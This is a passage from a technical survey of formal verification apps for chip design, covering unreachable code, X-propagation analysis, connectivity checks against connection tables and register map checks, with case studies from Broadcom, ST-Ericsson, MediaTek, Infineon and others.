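Even a correct proof that a line is unreachable doesn't settle whether to exclude it from coverage. If an engineer connects the buffer's `push` input to a constant 0 by mistake, the count never leaves 0, `full` never goes high, and the app correctly proves OVERFLOW unreachable. The proof would be the same if the engineer had disabled the input on purpose, as in NVIDIA's copies. Excluding the line automatically would remove the coverage gap that would have led to the wiring fault.

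The fault can also lie in the block itself. If a team raises `DEPTH` to 16 but leaves `count` at four bits, the counter can't go above 15 and wraps to 0 on the sixteenth push, so the buffer appears empty when it holds 16 entries. OVERFLOW is again unreachable, this time because of a serious bug. *Calling All Engines* (Eben Aimine and Hansen, 2024) shows a state machine with an unreachable state and unreachable transitions, followed by a second run after a repair.

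Other dead code is harmless. According to Mentor's tutorial, designers often leave old branches behind when they change a design. At Microsoft, automatically generated register code contained simulation hooks that could never run. The buffer's OFF line looks like a mistake to someone who knows only the eight-entry version, but it has a purpose when the depth is 0. OpenTitan's security alerts are unreachable in a fault-free circuit, and a team that excludes them still has to test them another way.

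Experts disagree on how strongly dead code suggests a bug. Chou, Kuo and Chang (2011), in *Facilitating Unreachable Code Diagnosis and Debugging*, state that dead code is usually associated with bugs. In *Identify and Resolve Missing Coverage Caused by Dead Logic*, guidance for a 2026 release of its modelling software, MathWorks similarly treats most dead logic as a design error and advises removing it where possible. These views fit handwritten, single-purpose code better than a configurable block, where much of the code is meant to be dead in any one chip.

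Software can help find the cause. Berryhill and Veneris, in *Automated Rectification Methodologies to Functional State-Space Unreachability*, present a method that identifies places where a change to the design could make a chosen state reachable. An engineer must first decide that the state should be reachable.

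## Tracing unknown values through a design

Coverage reports can also count code as tested when the chip can never run it. One cause is X, the simulator's value for an unknown signal. In *The Dangers of Living with an X*, a paper from the processor designer ARM, Turpin (2003) explains that an X can lead the simulator into a branch that no combination of 0s and 1s can reach. An X can also keep the simulator out of a branch that the silicon may take, so a test can pass even though the chip will fail. X-propagation apps search for unknown values that could cause such differences between the simulation and the chip.

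### Where unknown values come from

A Verilog signal can have four values: 0, 1, X (unknown), and Z (undriven). A flip-flop that shows X in simulation may hold a different value on the chip each time the power comes on. Synthesis tools, unlike simulators, treat an X in the code as "don't care" and choose whichever value gives simpler logic.

The most common source of unknown values is a register (one or more flip-flops that store a value) without a reset. Designers often omit the reset on purpose. According to Siemens' *Reducing Area and Power Consumption while Increasing Performance with Formal-based ‘X’ Verification*, flip-flops without a reset are often much smaller, use less power and can run faster. *NRFs Identification & Signoff with GLS Validation*, an Intel poster by Misra, Kulkarni and Sinha, reports about 1.26 million such flip-flops in a single chip. A register with a reset can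 also stay unknown. A synchronous reset takes effect only at a clock edge, so it does nothing if the clock is stopped while the reset is active.

Reading outside an array also produces X, as in the 47-element example. Designers write other X's into the code to give the synthesis tool more freedom, to model a memory whose output is unknown, or to flag a state that should never occur.

Chips that switch off idle blocks have another source of X's. When a block loses power, the simulator sets every signal inside it to X until the power returns. Meanwhile, isolation cells hold the block's outputs at known values, and retention registers save their contents and restore them afterwards. *X-Propagation Woes*, a Real Intent paper by Piper and Vimjam, reports that one customer wanted to analyse X's mainly to learn how few of these cells it could use, since they are expensive and consume power themselves.

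### X-optimism

The standard example is a 3-bit counter from a paper by engineers at Broadcom, Zhao, Yan and Feng, in *Practical Approach Using a Formal App to Detect X-Optimism-Related RTL Bugs*. In SystemVerilog, it looks like this:

```
logic [2:0] count;

always_ff @(posedge clk or negedge rstn)
  if (!rstn)   count <= 0;
  else if (en) count <= count + 1;
```

Suppose `count` is 7 and `en` goes to X for one cycle. Verilog runs the branch of an `if` only when the condition is known to be true, so the simulator leaves the count at 7. On the chip, `en` is either 0 or 1, and if it is 1, the counter wraps round to 0. The accurate result would be X in all three bits, because 7 is 111 in binary and 0 is 000. Zhao and colleagues call it X-optimism when the simulator continues with a definite value although the value on the chip is uncertain.

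A `case` statement has the same problem. If its selecting signal is X and no branch matches, the simulator takes the default branch, or keeps the old value if there is no default.

An undriven signal can have the same effect. Sutherland's *I'm Still In Love With My X!* describes a processor that never needs to load a new value into its program counter, so the designer leaves the active-low load input unconnected. The simulator treats the floating input as "don't load", and the counter advances correctly in every test. But the physical chip may sense the input as 0, and the counter will then load an arbitrary value on every clock cycle.

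Synthesis can turn an X in the code into a fault that depends on the tool's choices. In one of Turpin's examples, the RTL assigns X to a signal for two input combinations, and an `if` then tests that signal. Synthesis may replace each X with 0 or 1, which gives four possible circuits. In two of them, a certain output can never be 1. The RTL simulation still shows that output going to 1, because the simulator takes the `else` branch whenever the signal is X.

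Simulation also depends on some optimism. At the start of a run, the 3-bit counter's reset signal changes from X to 0. Verilog counts this as a falling edge, which triggers the reset. A simulator that treated the edge as uncertain would leave the counter's value unknown. Sutherland uses "X-optimism" more broadly, for any operation that turns an X into a known value, including `0 & X`, which simulators correctly evaluate as 0.

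### X-pessimism

X-pessimism is the opposite error, in which the simulator shows an X although the silicon's value is certain. For example, `a & ~a` is 0 whether `a` is 0 or 1, but if `a` is X, the simulator evaluates `~a` as X and then `X & X` as X. It does not track that the second X is the inverse of the first.

In *Challenges of VHDL X-propagation Simulations*, Baddam and Sukhija found the same loss of information in a register that clears itself, which would be written in Verilog as `if (a) a <= 0;`. On the chip, `a` is 0 after the first clock edge whatever its initial value, but in simulation it stays at X forever.

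Pessimism rarely hides bugs, but it makes them harder to find. Engineers have traditionally looked for X-related bugs by simulating the gates that synthesis produces, because gates have no `if` statements to cause optimism. But gate-level simulation is slow, comes late in a project and produces many false X's that engineers must trace and remove, so Broadcom ran only a minority of its tests this way. Replacing each X with a random 0 or 1 avoids the false X's, but simulation can't practically try every combination, since even 32 unreset bits have more than four billion possible starting values.

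Some simulators offer a mode that runs both branches when a condition is X and merges the results. Bits that agree keep their value, and bits that differ become X. Piper and Vimjam tried a similar model on an open-source controller for the I2C serial bus. A test that had passed now failed because the controller acknowledged an invalid address. This method needs no new tests, but it can find only the problems that the existing tests trigger.

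### Comparing a design with itself

A formal tool can define the problem without using X at all. An unknown bit may be either 0 or 1, and it reaches a target signal if two runs with the same inputs, but different choices for that bit, give the target different values. To search for such runs, the tool makes two copies of the design and gives both the same inputs. Flip-flops with a reset start with the same values in both copies, while those without one may start differently. Let s and s′ be the states of the two copies, i the shared inputs and t the value of the target. For a difference at depth *k*, the tool asks the solver to satisfy

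I(s₀) ∧ I(s′₀) ∧ T(s₀, i₀, s₁) ∧ T(s′₀, i₀, s′₁) ∧ … ∧ t(sₖ) ≠ t(s′ₖ)

Here, *I* fixes only the flip-flops that have a reset. Every X that arises later, for example from an out-of-range read, adds another bit that can be 0 or 1 independently in each copy.

This method avoids both kinds of error. In the counter example, one copy has `en` at 1 and wraps to 0 while the other has `en` at 0 and stays at 7, so the tool reports a difference. For `a & ~a`, both copies produce 0. The two copies of the self-clearing register can differ before the first clock edge but not after it.

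Baddam and Sukhija credit Turpin with the idea of comparing a design with itself and say that Cadence's JasperGold can do this. Nordstrom's *Comparing your design to itself* (2016) describes using Synopsys' equivalence checker SEQ in the same way. If the outputs of the two copies always match, an uninitialised register can safely remain without a reset.

*RTL2RTL Formal Equivalence* (KiranKumar, Gupta and Bindumadhava, 2014) describes how Intel used the method on a graphics design. The engineers first set all unreset flip-flops to 0 in both copies and confirmed that the outputs matched. They then removed this restriction, so any new mismatch had to come from those flip-flops. A faster version sets them all to 0 in one copy and all to 1 in the other, but it can miss bugs that depend on a mixture of values. For example, if an output is the exclusive-or of two unreset flip-flops, it is 0 in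 both copies, but on the chip it is 1 whenever the flip-flops differ. KiranKumar and colleagues therefore recommend the faster version for finding bugs, not for proving that none exist.

The other common encoding uses one copy of the design but two bits for each signal. YosysHQ's *xprop*, a command in the open-source synthesis tool Yosys, can split a signal `a` into a value bit `a_d` and a mask bit `a_x`, which is 1 when `a` is unknown. If unknown signals have a value bit of 0, the mask for an AND gate `c = a & b` is

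`c_x = (a_x & b_x) | (a_x & b_d) | (a_d & b_x)`

The output is therefore unknown if both inputs are unknown, or if one is unknown and the other is 1. The property to prove is that the target's mask bit is always 0. As YosysHQ's *Equivalence and X-Propagation* explains, Yosys avoids the optimism of `if` by producing an X wherever the two branches disagree. The pessimism remains because the mask doesn't record where an X came from, so `a & ~a` still counts as unknown when `a` is unknown. This encoding can raise false alarms that comparing two copies would avoid.

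### Which signals the app checks

Broadcom used a Jasper app that generates a property for each clock, each reset, each output port, and each condition in an `if` or `case` statement. Users can add other signals. An X on a clock or reset can change many flip-flops at once, and optimism arises when a condition is X. The app reports an unknown value in a data register only if the value can reach one of these targets.

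These properties check whether the chip behaves predictably rather than correctly, so they need no specification. A circuit that acknowledges every request one cycle late passes, because both copies of it are late in the same way.

### Broadcom's procedure

The app could not handle an entire chip, or even a large subsystem, so Zhao and colleagues first look for sources of X and then run the app only around them. Their procedure has six steps:

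1. Write RTL that produces few X's. Reset as many registers as possible, preferably with an asynchronous reset, which works even if the clock is stopped, and avoid assigning X in the code.
2. Run a linter to find undriven wires and wires with several drivers.
3. Run a formal reset analysis, which applies the reset sequence and lists the registers that are still unknown afterwards. Unlike a linter, it detects a reset with the wrong polarity or a clock that isn't running.
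4. Run the automatic code checks for out-of-range indices and reachable X assignments.
5. Find the smallest module that contains both the source of an X and the logic that uses it. Describe its clocks, resets and X sources to the app, and let it generate and check the properties.
6. If some properties remain undecided, allow more time, try another solver or simplify the design with black boxes. For any that still have no proof, rerun the simulation tests in the mode that merges both branches.

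The procedure doesn't cover X's from powered-down blocks, because engineers specify power switching in a separate file that the app could not interpret. Zhao and colleagues call this a major shortcoming.

Newer tools automate parts of the first four steps. *Qihe* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) presents a program that analyses Verilog code without simulating it or searching its states. In about five minutes, it ran 20 analyses, including one for missing resets, on a processor system with 1.8 million lines of code. It found incorrectly reset registers in a RISC-V processor, which the developers confirmed, and a hardware Trojan (a malicious circuit) that relied on X to stay hidden. *Arch* (Zhao, 2026) describes a hardware language in which designers can link a register to the flag that marks its data as valid. This catches a flag that goes high before the circuit has written the data. Zhao still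 recommends adding formal X-propagation checks.

### The power controller

Broadcom's first case study concerns a controller that puts the four cores of an application processor to sleep and wakes them up. The team had already run extensive random simulation on the block and further tests on the whole chip. It had also run a linter, and the designer had waived the remaining warnings.

The formal reset analysis found four flip-flops whose values were unknown in the first clock cycle after reset. All four had known values by the next cycle, so the problem would be easy to overlook in a waveform. One looked suspicious when the engineers traced it through the RTL. They set up the X-propagation app in a few minutes, and it quickly reported several violations, all caused by that flip-flop.

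The flip-flop held the signal `strong_switch_timeout`, which helped determine the next state of the controller's state machine. In simulation, the X always kept the machine in its power-on state for the first cycle. In silicon, the flip-flop could start at 1 or 0, and the machine could jump to either of two states that the designers didn't intend at that point. Broadcom found the bug before sending the chip for manufacture. The other three flip-flops also had unknown values, but the app traced none of the violations to them.

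### The audio processor

The second case study began after the chip had been made. Broadcom had reused a 16-channel audio block from an earlier chip and added a debug channel. The team extended the old tests to cover all 17 channels, numbered 0 to 16, and every test passed. Months into testing the silicon, engineers found that the system hung whenever it used channel 16.

Gate-level simulation reproduced the fault. The block stored channel requests in a 17-bit signal, but the channel number could mistakenly become 17, one above the highest valid index. The RTL simulator read an X for the missing request, treated it as "no request" and returned the state machine to idle. In silicon, the same read could return 1 and keep the machine in the state that grants access to a channel.

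The engineers then tested which tools would have caught the bug earlier. When they reran the channel 16 tests in a simulator that merged both branches, the tests correctly failed. The X-propagation app also found many violations in the module that contained the bug, but the engineers had chosen that module because they already knew where the bug was. When they ran the app on the whole audio block with the same two-hour limit, it reported no violations. It had proved each property only up to a limited number of cycles, and the bug would appear only in later cycles.

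The automatic code checks did better, quickly reporting the out-of-range index when run on the whole block and providing waveforms that showed how it occurred. They only had to determine whether the index could reach 17, while the X-propagation app also had to follow the resulting X to a target. Broadcom's procedure therefore runs the code checks first.

Broadcom disabled channel 16 in software instead of changing the hardware. To check this solution, the engineers added constraints describing what the software would do and reran the app on the small module. This time it proved every property. In their slides, Zhao and colleagues describe this as proof of absolute safety, but the proof covers only X-propagation in that module and depends on the software always behaving as the constraints say.

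### Inconclusive results and black boxes

The run on the whole audio block was not unusual. In *Automated Formal Verification of X Propagation with Respect to Testability Issues*, Dehbashi, Tille and colleagues used a Cadence tool to check whether X's could reach the scan flip-flops in four cores from the chipmaker Infineon. A tester reads these flip-flops to find manufacturing defects, and a single X there can corrupt the test result. Their software generated one property for each flip-flop it checked.

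| Core | Gates | Properties | Proved | Failed | Inconclusive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3,462 | 248 | 16 | 0 | 232 |
| 2 | 6,892 | 407 | 32 | 0 | 375 |
| 3 | 12,912 | 789 | 0 | 166 | 623 |
| 4 | 221,671 | 189 | 2 | 0 | 187 |

Overall, 87% of the properties were inconclusive. Each property had a time limit of between ten seconds and five minutes, so longer runs might have settled more of them. When the researchers used the outputs of the first three cores as targets instead, half of the properties were inconclusive.

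Removing X's from a design makes proofs easier because the solver has fewer free choices to consider. ARM removed more than 5,500 X's from one processor core, and Turpin reports that this cut the time for its automatic dead-code checks from a weekend to less than two hours.

Black boxes also reduce the work, but they carry a risk here that they don't have in ordinary property checking, where their outputs can take any value. In Broadcom's setup, the app assumed that a black box never outputs an X unless the engineer said otherwise, so its outputs could take any value but had to be the same in both copies. The app will therefore miss an X if the real block is a memory that outputs unknown data when it isn't selected, or if an X from elsewhere passes through the block. Zhao and colleagues consider black boxes safe in most situations, but this is true only if the engineer has ruled out both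 possibilities.

### Deciding which X's are harmless

Most X's in a design do no harm. Piper and Vimjam give the example of a shared address bus that no device is driving. Its value is unknown, but this matters only if another device reads it at that moment. Nordstrom notes that registers in a data path usually need no reset because the first real data overwrites their initial contents, but an unknown value in control logic can start a state machine in an illegal state.

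An X-propagation app can recognise some harmless X's without a hand-written property. In one of Turpin's examples, a state machine assigns X to the next value of a counter while the counter is disabled. A check for reachable X assignments will flag the line. To show that the assignment was safe, Turpin wrote a property requiring the counter to be disabled in that state. A comparison of two copies of the design doesn't need this property, because the difference between them never enters the counter.

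The app requires an engineer's input when an X is harmless for a reason outside the block. For example, a block may output unknown data while its `valid` signal is low, and its neighbour may ignore the data until `valid` goes high. The generated property fails because an X reaches an output. An engineer who knows the convention can replace the property with one that forbids X's only while `valid` is high. Turpin proposed a standard assertion of this kind, with a signal that specifies when the value matters. The app can generate the rule against X's automatically, but choosing that signal requires knowledge of the design.

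Missing constraints also cause false alarms. KiranKumar and colleagues often saw X's that arose only from input combinations the design would never receive. As with the automatic code checks, engineers can add constraints or waive the violations.

On large chips, designers have to make many of these decisions in bulk. Misra and colleagues waived flip-flops in pipelines and data paths as a group and used gate-level simulation to look for critical ones among those involved in starting the chip. This reduced the 1.26 million unreset flip-flops to 8,000 for designers to review, which took two weeks. The poster also describes what can happen when a critical flip-flop is overlooked. On an earlier chip, a fault linked to unreset flip-flops made the silicon hang, reduced the yield of working chips by 8% and took one person-year to debug.

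A team can also hide a real fault by suppressing a warning. In *SIMT-Aware Lockstep Verification and Functional-Coverage Closure Methodology*, Moussa, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found such a fault in Vortex, an open-source graphics processor, when they restored an assertion that had been silenced. A flip-flop in the circuit that distributes the reset signal had no reset of its own, so the reset was unknown for one cycle. The simulator treated the unknown reset as inactive and kept running.

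## Checking wiring against a connection table

A connectivity app starts from a connection table, a spreadsheet or XML file that lists which signals should be connected, when, and with what delay. The app then tries to prove that the assembled chip design matches each row.

### Why chips have so many connections

A large chip combines blocks from many teams and suppliers. In *Using Formal Verification to Exhaustively Verify SoC Assemblies*, Ranerup and Handover describe a phone modem from ST-Ericsson with about 50 blocks, 400 memories and 200 clocks. One subsystem alone had 3,500 point-to-point connections.

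Many connections run through multiplexers, switches that pass on one of several inputs, because a chip has far more internal signals than pins and the signals have to share. *Connecting the Dots*, Cadence engineer Ju's account of an unnamed customer's work in 2013, describes a 32-bit output port in which each bit could come from any of up to 256 signals, for a total of up to 8,192 possible connections. The wiring also changes often. Up to half of the customer's test signals and sequences could differ from one project to the next.

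To test one connection in simulation, an engineer has to put the chip into the mode that opens the path, change the source and watch the destination. Reaching that mode can take a long configuration sequence. Even if both signals change together, a third signal may have caused the change. Two swapped wires in a bus go unnoticed unless a test sends a value in which those two bits differ. ST-Ericsson ran many of its tests as software on the chip's own processors, but software can't normally observe individual signals.

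Ju's customer used to test an arbitrary selection of connections by forcing a value onto one end of each path and observing the other end. The team needed 10 to 15 types of test, which took two to three months to build, but the top-level wiring information was often complete only two months before the design was due to go to manufacture. The tests missed a block that received clock B instead of clock A, a mistake that the formal check found. The two clocks were identical in normal operation, so the mistake mattered only when one of them was off.

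### From a row to an assertion

Cypress used Mentor's connectivity app on the configurable block described earlier, in which software settings determine how signals travel between islands of logic. With shortened signal names, one row of a typical table looks like this:

```
type,src,dest,cond,delay
cond,route_in[0],route_out[0],(route_cfg && !sync)
```

The top line names the columns. The setting `route_cfg` opens the route, and `sync` adds a flip-flop to it. From the row, the app generates an assertion equivalent to

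`assert property (@($global_clock) (route_cfg && !sync) |-> route_in[0] == route_out[0]);`

Whenever the route is open without the flip-flop, the input and output must have the same value. The app stores the general form, `cond |-> src == dest`, in a small module and fills in the signals for each row.

With `sync` on, the value arrives one cycle later, so the route needs another row:

`cond_dly,route_in[0],route_out[0],(route_cfg && sync),1`

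Ikram, DErrico and colleagues, in *Connectivity and Beyond*, slides from the chipmaker Marvell, give the general property for a delayed connection:

`enable[*hold] |-> dest == $past(src, delay)`

`$past(src, 1)` is the source's value one cycle earlier. The hold count is the number of cycles the enabling condition must already have lasted. Without it, the tool could open a route and immediately report a failure, because the flip-flop would still hold a value from before the route opened.

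Some outputs should hold a constant value when not in use. The row `cond_tied_low,route_out[10],disable[10]` requires `disable[10] |-> route_out[10] == 0`. In the paper by Burns and colleagues, the comment above this row describes bit 0, although the row names bit 10. The comment has no effect, but the same mistake in the row would make the app check the wrong wire. Mentor's app supported fifteen types of row, including inverted connections.

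Equality is too strict for some wiring. A block's reset may respond to a pin, to software and to the power supply, so it will not always match any one of them. Ranerup and Handover therefore write one implication per source, such as `reset1 == 0 |-> blocka.rstn == 0`, where 0 means the reset is active. These assertions are weaker than equality because a block whose reset is permanently active satisfies all of them, so they need a further check that the reset can be released.

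### Paths and signals

An equality assertion also doesn't check direction, so the one for `route_in[0]` and `route_out[0]` would pass if the output drove the input, or if a third signal drove both. Connectivity apps therefore also look for a *structural connection*, a path through the design's wires and logic from the source to the destination. In Marvell's definition, the path must run in the right direction, have the same width at both ends, and contain no more flip-flops than the delay in the table.

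A *functional connection* is a path along which a signal can travel. If the path passes through an AND gate whose other input is always 0, the structural connection exists but the signal can't get through. The same is true if the path passes through a multiplexer that never selects that input.

A structural check is quick because it follows wires without searching the circuit's states. In *Formal Verification of Connections at SoC-level*, Yang, Das and colleagues ran one on a MediaTek chip with 64 million register bits. The check finished in two hours but could not detect blocked paths. In *Statically Verifying RTL Connectivity with Synopsys*, Murphy (2025) considers formal methods ineffective for chips with more than a billion instances and recommends static checks for the test logic. Static checks can also propagate constants, so they would catch the AND gate with an input fixed at 0. Murphy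 cites a Synopsys engineer who said such a tool checked 100 billion pairs of points on one design in less than a day.

On three sections of a Marvell chip, however, the formal app finished 7 to 23 times faster than a static tool. The app failed to reach a result on a fourth section, which had 2,400 connections.

### Why the proofs are cheap

Yang and colleagues first wrote MediaTek's connections as ordinary assertions and ran a general-purpose property checker on the whole chip without black boxes, but the checker had not finished after 24 hours.

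A connectivity property depends only on the two end points and whatever lies between them. The engineer can turn the blocks at both ends into black boxes, so the tool can give the source any value without modeling how the real block would produce it. If the settings also come from a black box, the tool can set any mode directly and skip the configuration sequence that simulation would need. Few paths contain more than a handful of flip-flops, so the search ends after a few cycles.

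Synopsys' app selects the black boxes automatically. On MediaTek's chip, this cut the time to check 173,981 reset connections from 35 hours to 40 minutes. The gain was much smaller for 447 connections to shared pins, where the time fell from 5.6 hours to 3.4, probably because the multiplexers and their control logic are part of the path and have to stay in the model.

Black boxes can still cause false alarms. If the path runs through a block that the engineer has turned into a black box, the block's output no longer follows its input, and the equality fails. Ju's customer wrote its list of black boxes by hand, and mistakes in the list caused many of the failures it had to investigate.

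Analog circuits are a firmer limit on formal connection checks. *Efficient Verification of a RADAR SoC Using Formal and Simulation-Based Methods* (2024) reports using Cadence's app to check connections through digital multiplexers. Connections through analog multiplexers had to be simulated because formal tools accept only code that synthesis can turn into gates.

### Rows that pass without meaning anything

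A row passes vacuously if its condition never holds. Suppose a two-bit setting selects the source of a route, and someone enters 4 instead of 3 in the table. Two bits can't represent 4, so the assertion never applies and the tool proves it. The fault can also be in the design. If a designer accidentally fixes `route_cfg` at 0, every row for the open route passes even though the route can never open.

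Apps can expose the problem by generating a cover point that checks whether the condition can occur. *JasperGold connectivity check*, a forum post by a Cadence user called sruti, describes a row that required a register to be 0 while the reset was active. The app proved the assertion but reported its cover point as unreachable. No one replied to the post, but the condition probably never arose because formal tools normally keep the reset inactive once the search begins.

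Signals that never change cause a similar problem. If a designer has mistakenly fixed both ends of a connection at 0, they are always equal and the row passes. In the forum thread *Need help in assertion based connectivity checking*, SnehalC asked about a connection that passed even though its waveform showed only 0 on both pins. JoergM replied that the waveform was just one example and that the proof covered every value, provided the tool had disconnected the logic that normally drives the source. If that logic was still in place, the proof might cover only some values. JoergM added that the next release of the Cadence tool would include cover points for stuck connections.

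ST-Ericsson wrote such cover points itself, to confirm that each signal could both rise and fall. Rows with a condition need more care. A multiplexer's output can change simply because the multiplexer switches to a different input, even if the input under test is stuck. Ranerup and Handover therefore require the condition to stay true while the signal changes:

`cover property (select2 && $stable(select2) && $rose(port2));`

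A matching cover point with `$fell` checks for the change from 1 to 0.

### What the checks found

Cypress checked four routing blocks. Two of them needed 5,266 rows each and the other two 5,127, and the app took two minutes per block. The whole job took a week, and Burns and colleagues estimate that it saved four person-weeks compared with simulation. It also revealed a major bug. They don't describe the bug, but they think simulation alone would probably have missed it before manufacture. The team then excluded the routing blocks' code from its simulation coverage, reasoning that the app had tested every path. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not suit every project.

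ST-Ericsson's engineers used the method on a larger scale, checking two subsystems with a total of 12,700 assertions. Scripts generated all but 1,100 of these without manual editing. The tool could run the complete set for the modem overnight, and it eventually proved every property. The engineers, who were not experts in formal verification, found about 100 bugs in a new design, ranging from simple wiring errors to faulty interfaces, and 40 in a later project with the same structure. Ranerup and Handover couldn't measure the effort saved, because the team kept adding checks that it had not planned to make in simulation.

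Other companies report similar benefits. Ju's customer reduced its connectivity work from three months to less than one. In *Framework for Automated Connectivity Checks for core and SOCs*, Tapadar, Singh and colleagues report finding at least 6 bugs in one Qualcomm project and more than 50 in another.

In MediaTek's largest reset check, 70,010 of the 173,981 connections (40%) failed. The team used a tool command to list the resets in the design, then checked whether a global reset reached each one. Registers that should keep their contents through that reset would also fail this check. Yang and colleagues don't report how many of the failures were faults.

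The largest figures come from vendors. OneSpin's *Connectivity specification and verification for multi-billion-gate chips* advertises an app for designs with more than a million connections. The company's announcement, which Embedded Computing Design published as *OneSpin Notches Up Formal Verification with Connectivity XL* (2019), reports that an unnamed chipmaker obtained conclusive proofs for over a million connections on one chip. The announcement gives no run times or bug counts.

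Connections between chips may soon make such numbers common. Manufacturers now combine several dies (separate pieces of silicon) in one package, and Siemens' *Verifying your 2.5/3D IC device assembly level netlist* (2026) reports that these packages often have more than a million pins. The check can still be easy, because the tool can treat every die as a black box. Walsh, Hou and Burkholder, writing for Siemens, report that checking two package designs took 30 and 56 seconds.

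### Finding the cause of a failure

When a row fails, the counterexample shows that the two ends differ but not where on the path the signal went wrong. *ConnChecker* (Do, Nguyen and Luu, 2026) describes a program, developed mainly at Infineon, that automates much of the search for that point. The program treats the design as a graph whose nodes are signals and whose edges are direct dependencies between them. It then uses Cadence's Jasper to sort each failure into one of three categories.

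**A connection check can fail even when the signal can travel from source to destination.** For example, the table may give no delay although the path contains a flip-flop. Other causes are bugs in the RTL and missing constraints. ConnChecker splits the path into its edges, generates a separate check for each one, and runs these checks in Jasper to find the edges that fail. It also uses Jasper to extract the actual connection for each failing edge from the RTL, including the condition under which the signal gets through, so an engineer can compare it with the specification.

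If a designer forgot a wire, there is no complete path to split, so ConnChecker works backwards from the destination and collects every signal that can affect it. It removes clocks, resets, selection signals and the chip's external inputs, and looks for signals that nothing else drives, since the loose end of a missing wire would be one of them. It then checks whether each of these signals reaches the destination under the condition in the original row. Those that do are the likely places where the path breaks off.

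**A path exists, but no signal can travel along it.** The AND gate with an input fixed at 0 is an example. An overly strict constraint or an incomplete set-up can also block the signal. ConnChecker again splits the path into edges, and uses Jasper's analysis of constraints to explain the blockage.

Do and colleagues tested the program on two production chips, a 60 GHz radar sensor and a much larger car microcontroller from Infineon's AURIX family. For each category, they chose twelve failing connections and compared how long debugging took manually and with ConnChecker. The table shows a short connection and the slowest manual case in each category, with times in minutes and seconds.

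| Failure | Chip | Edges in path | Manual | With ConnChecker |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Signal can travel, check fails | Radar | 6 | 1:33 | 1:20 |
| | Microcontroller | 47 | 29:44 | 5:20 |
| No path | Radar | 6 | 1:33 | 1:10 |
| | Microcontroller | 41 | 30:24 | 8:12 |
| Path blocked | Radar | 7 | 2:12 | 2:30 |
| | Microcontroller | 47 | 26:34 | 5:53 |

Over all 36 cases, the total time fell from about 10.1 hours to 2.7. Almost all of the saving came from the longer connections, because an engineer can trace a short one in a schematic about as quickly as the program can. Do and colleagues selected the cases themselves and don't state who did the manual debugging or how well they knew the chips, so the average saving in ordinary use could be quite different.

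ConnChecker has trouble when several paths lead from the source to the destination, which is common where analog and digital circuits meet. It analyses all of them, and a designer may have to decide which one the table refers to. Checking buses is also slow, because the program treats a 64-bit bus as 64 separate connections.

Even after locating a mismatch precisely, engineers still have to decide whether to correct the table or the RTL. If the table gives no delay but the path contains a flip-flop, either could be wrong. Tapadar and colleagues found this hard to resolve at Qualcomm when errors surfaced late in a project, because doing so required the block designers, the chip designers and the verification team.

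### Who writes the table

At MediaTek, each module's owner delivers a table of the signals the module exchanges with the chip's pins. Cypress' engineers worked from their block's functional specification, which already described most of the block by how its parts connect. They estimate that a table typically takes one to two days to write. ST-Ericsson drew on many documents, including integration spreadsheets, lists of ports and memories, and descriptions of the clocks and power supplies. Its scripts could use only machine-readable documents, so over time the company put more of its specifications into that form.

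Writing every row by hand is impractical on the largest designs. Qualcomm uses rules with wildcards, so one row can require a clock to reach every port whose name ends in `_clk`. OneSpin's app similarly expands compact rules into a detailed table. Some apps can also compute a table from an existing design.

ST-Ericsson and Marvell generate both the RTL for the wiring and the table for the check from the same files. Ranerup and Handover give several reasons for running the check even though the RTL and the table share a source. The scripts that generate the RTL can have bugs, errors can arise where one generated subsystem sits inside another, and engineers sometimes change the RTL late in a project without updating the spreadsheet. Cadence adds that wiring can go wrong when engineers insert test circuits or power-saving logic. However, if the shared files specify a wrong connection, the RTL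 and the table will contain the same error and the check will pass.

A missing row causes no failure either, because the app generates no assertion for that connection. Siemens' app can list ports that no row mentions. In one of the package designs, it listed two thermal sensor pins that the designer had left unconnected on purpose. Marvell looked for missing rows by inserting faults into the wiring, such as fixing a signal at 0 or inverting it, and checking whether any assertion failed. In one module, the assertions detected 240 of 243 faults. The other three affected the clock signal `clk_obs`, which was in the RTL but not in the table.

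A gap in the specification, such as not stating which setting opens a route, also tempts the table's author to look up the answer in the RTL, because that is the quickest way to complete the row. The row will then pass even if the designer chose the wrong setting, as with the copied delay in the request-and-acknowledge example. Burns and colleagues say that one of their main concerns is writing the table without reading the RTL, and that Cypress always tests against its specification. They found that this required better specifications, since the author of a table needs exact signal names, conditions and delays.

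The rule doesn't have to cover every entry. Ranerup and Handover allow scripts to take the location of each memory from the RTL, because the check tests whether the power control signals reach the memories, not where the memories are. The scripts recognise memories by their names, so this works only if every designer follows the naming convention. The scripts would leave a memory that doesn't follow it out of the table, and nobody would check its power connections.

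## Checking registers against a register map

Software controls a hardware block by reading and writing the block's registers. Each register has an address, like a location in memory. When a processor writes to that address, a bus carries the value to the block, which stores it in flip-flops and acts on it. Software reads status registers to check, for example, whether new data has arrived. Most registers consist of several fields, each a bit or group of bits with its own meaning.

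A register map is a file that lists these registers with their addresses, reset values and access policies. An access policy defines what happens when software reads or writes a field. Register apps turn each entry in the map into properties, much as connectivity apps do with the rows of a connection table. The logic behind each register is simple, but a block can have thousands of registers. *Leveraging Formal to Verify SoC Register Map* (Elaydi and Barandiaran, Marvell and Cadence) reports that register errors are fairly common, and that software usually can't work around them because it depends on the registers to control the hardware.

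### Formats for register maps

The simplest format is a CSV file, a plain-text table with one row per field. IP-XACT is an XML format that also describes a block's ports and connections. The training slides *IP-XACT Demystified* trace its history back to 2004, and it became an IEEE standard in 2009. SystemRDL is a language specifically for registers. Accellera, an industry standards body, publishes SystemRDL and maintains IP-XACT. Tools can use one such file to generate RTL, documentation, simulation tests and the header files that programmers use to write drivers.

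Siemens' app, which was named RegisterCheck when Cypress tried it, accepts CSV or IP-XACT. With some columns left out, one row of Cypress' map looks like this:

```
register,address,width,field,offset,field_width,access,reset
botsel_l,0x00007808,32,clk_sel1,2,2,RW,0x0
```

The field `clk_sel1` occupies bits 2 and 3 of a 32-bit register. Software can read and write it (RW), and its value after reset is 0.

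### From one row to its properties

Suppose `wr` and `rd` are high when the bus completes a write or a read, and `hit` is high when the address is 0x7808. If a write takes effect in the next cycle, the row translates into four properties:

```
$rose(rst_n)    |-> clk_sel1 == 0
wr && hit       |=> clk_sel1 == $past(wdata[3:2])
!(wr && hit)    |=> clk_sel1 == $past(clk_sel1)
rd && hit       |-> rdata[3:2] == clk_sel1
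```

The first requires the field to be 0 when the reset ends. The other three require that a write store bits 2 and 3 of the data, that the field keep its value if no write to its address occurs, and that a read return the stored value. The tool suspends these three during reset.

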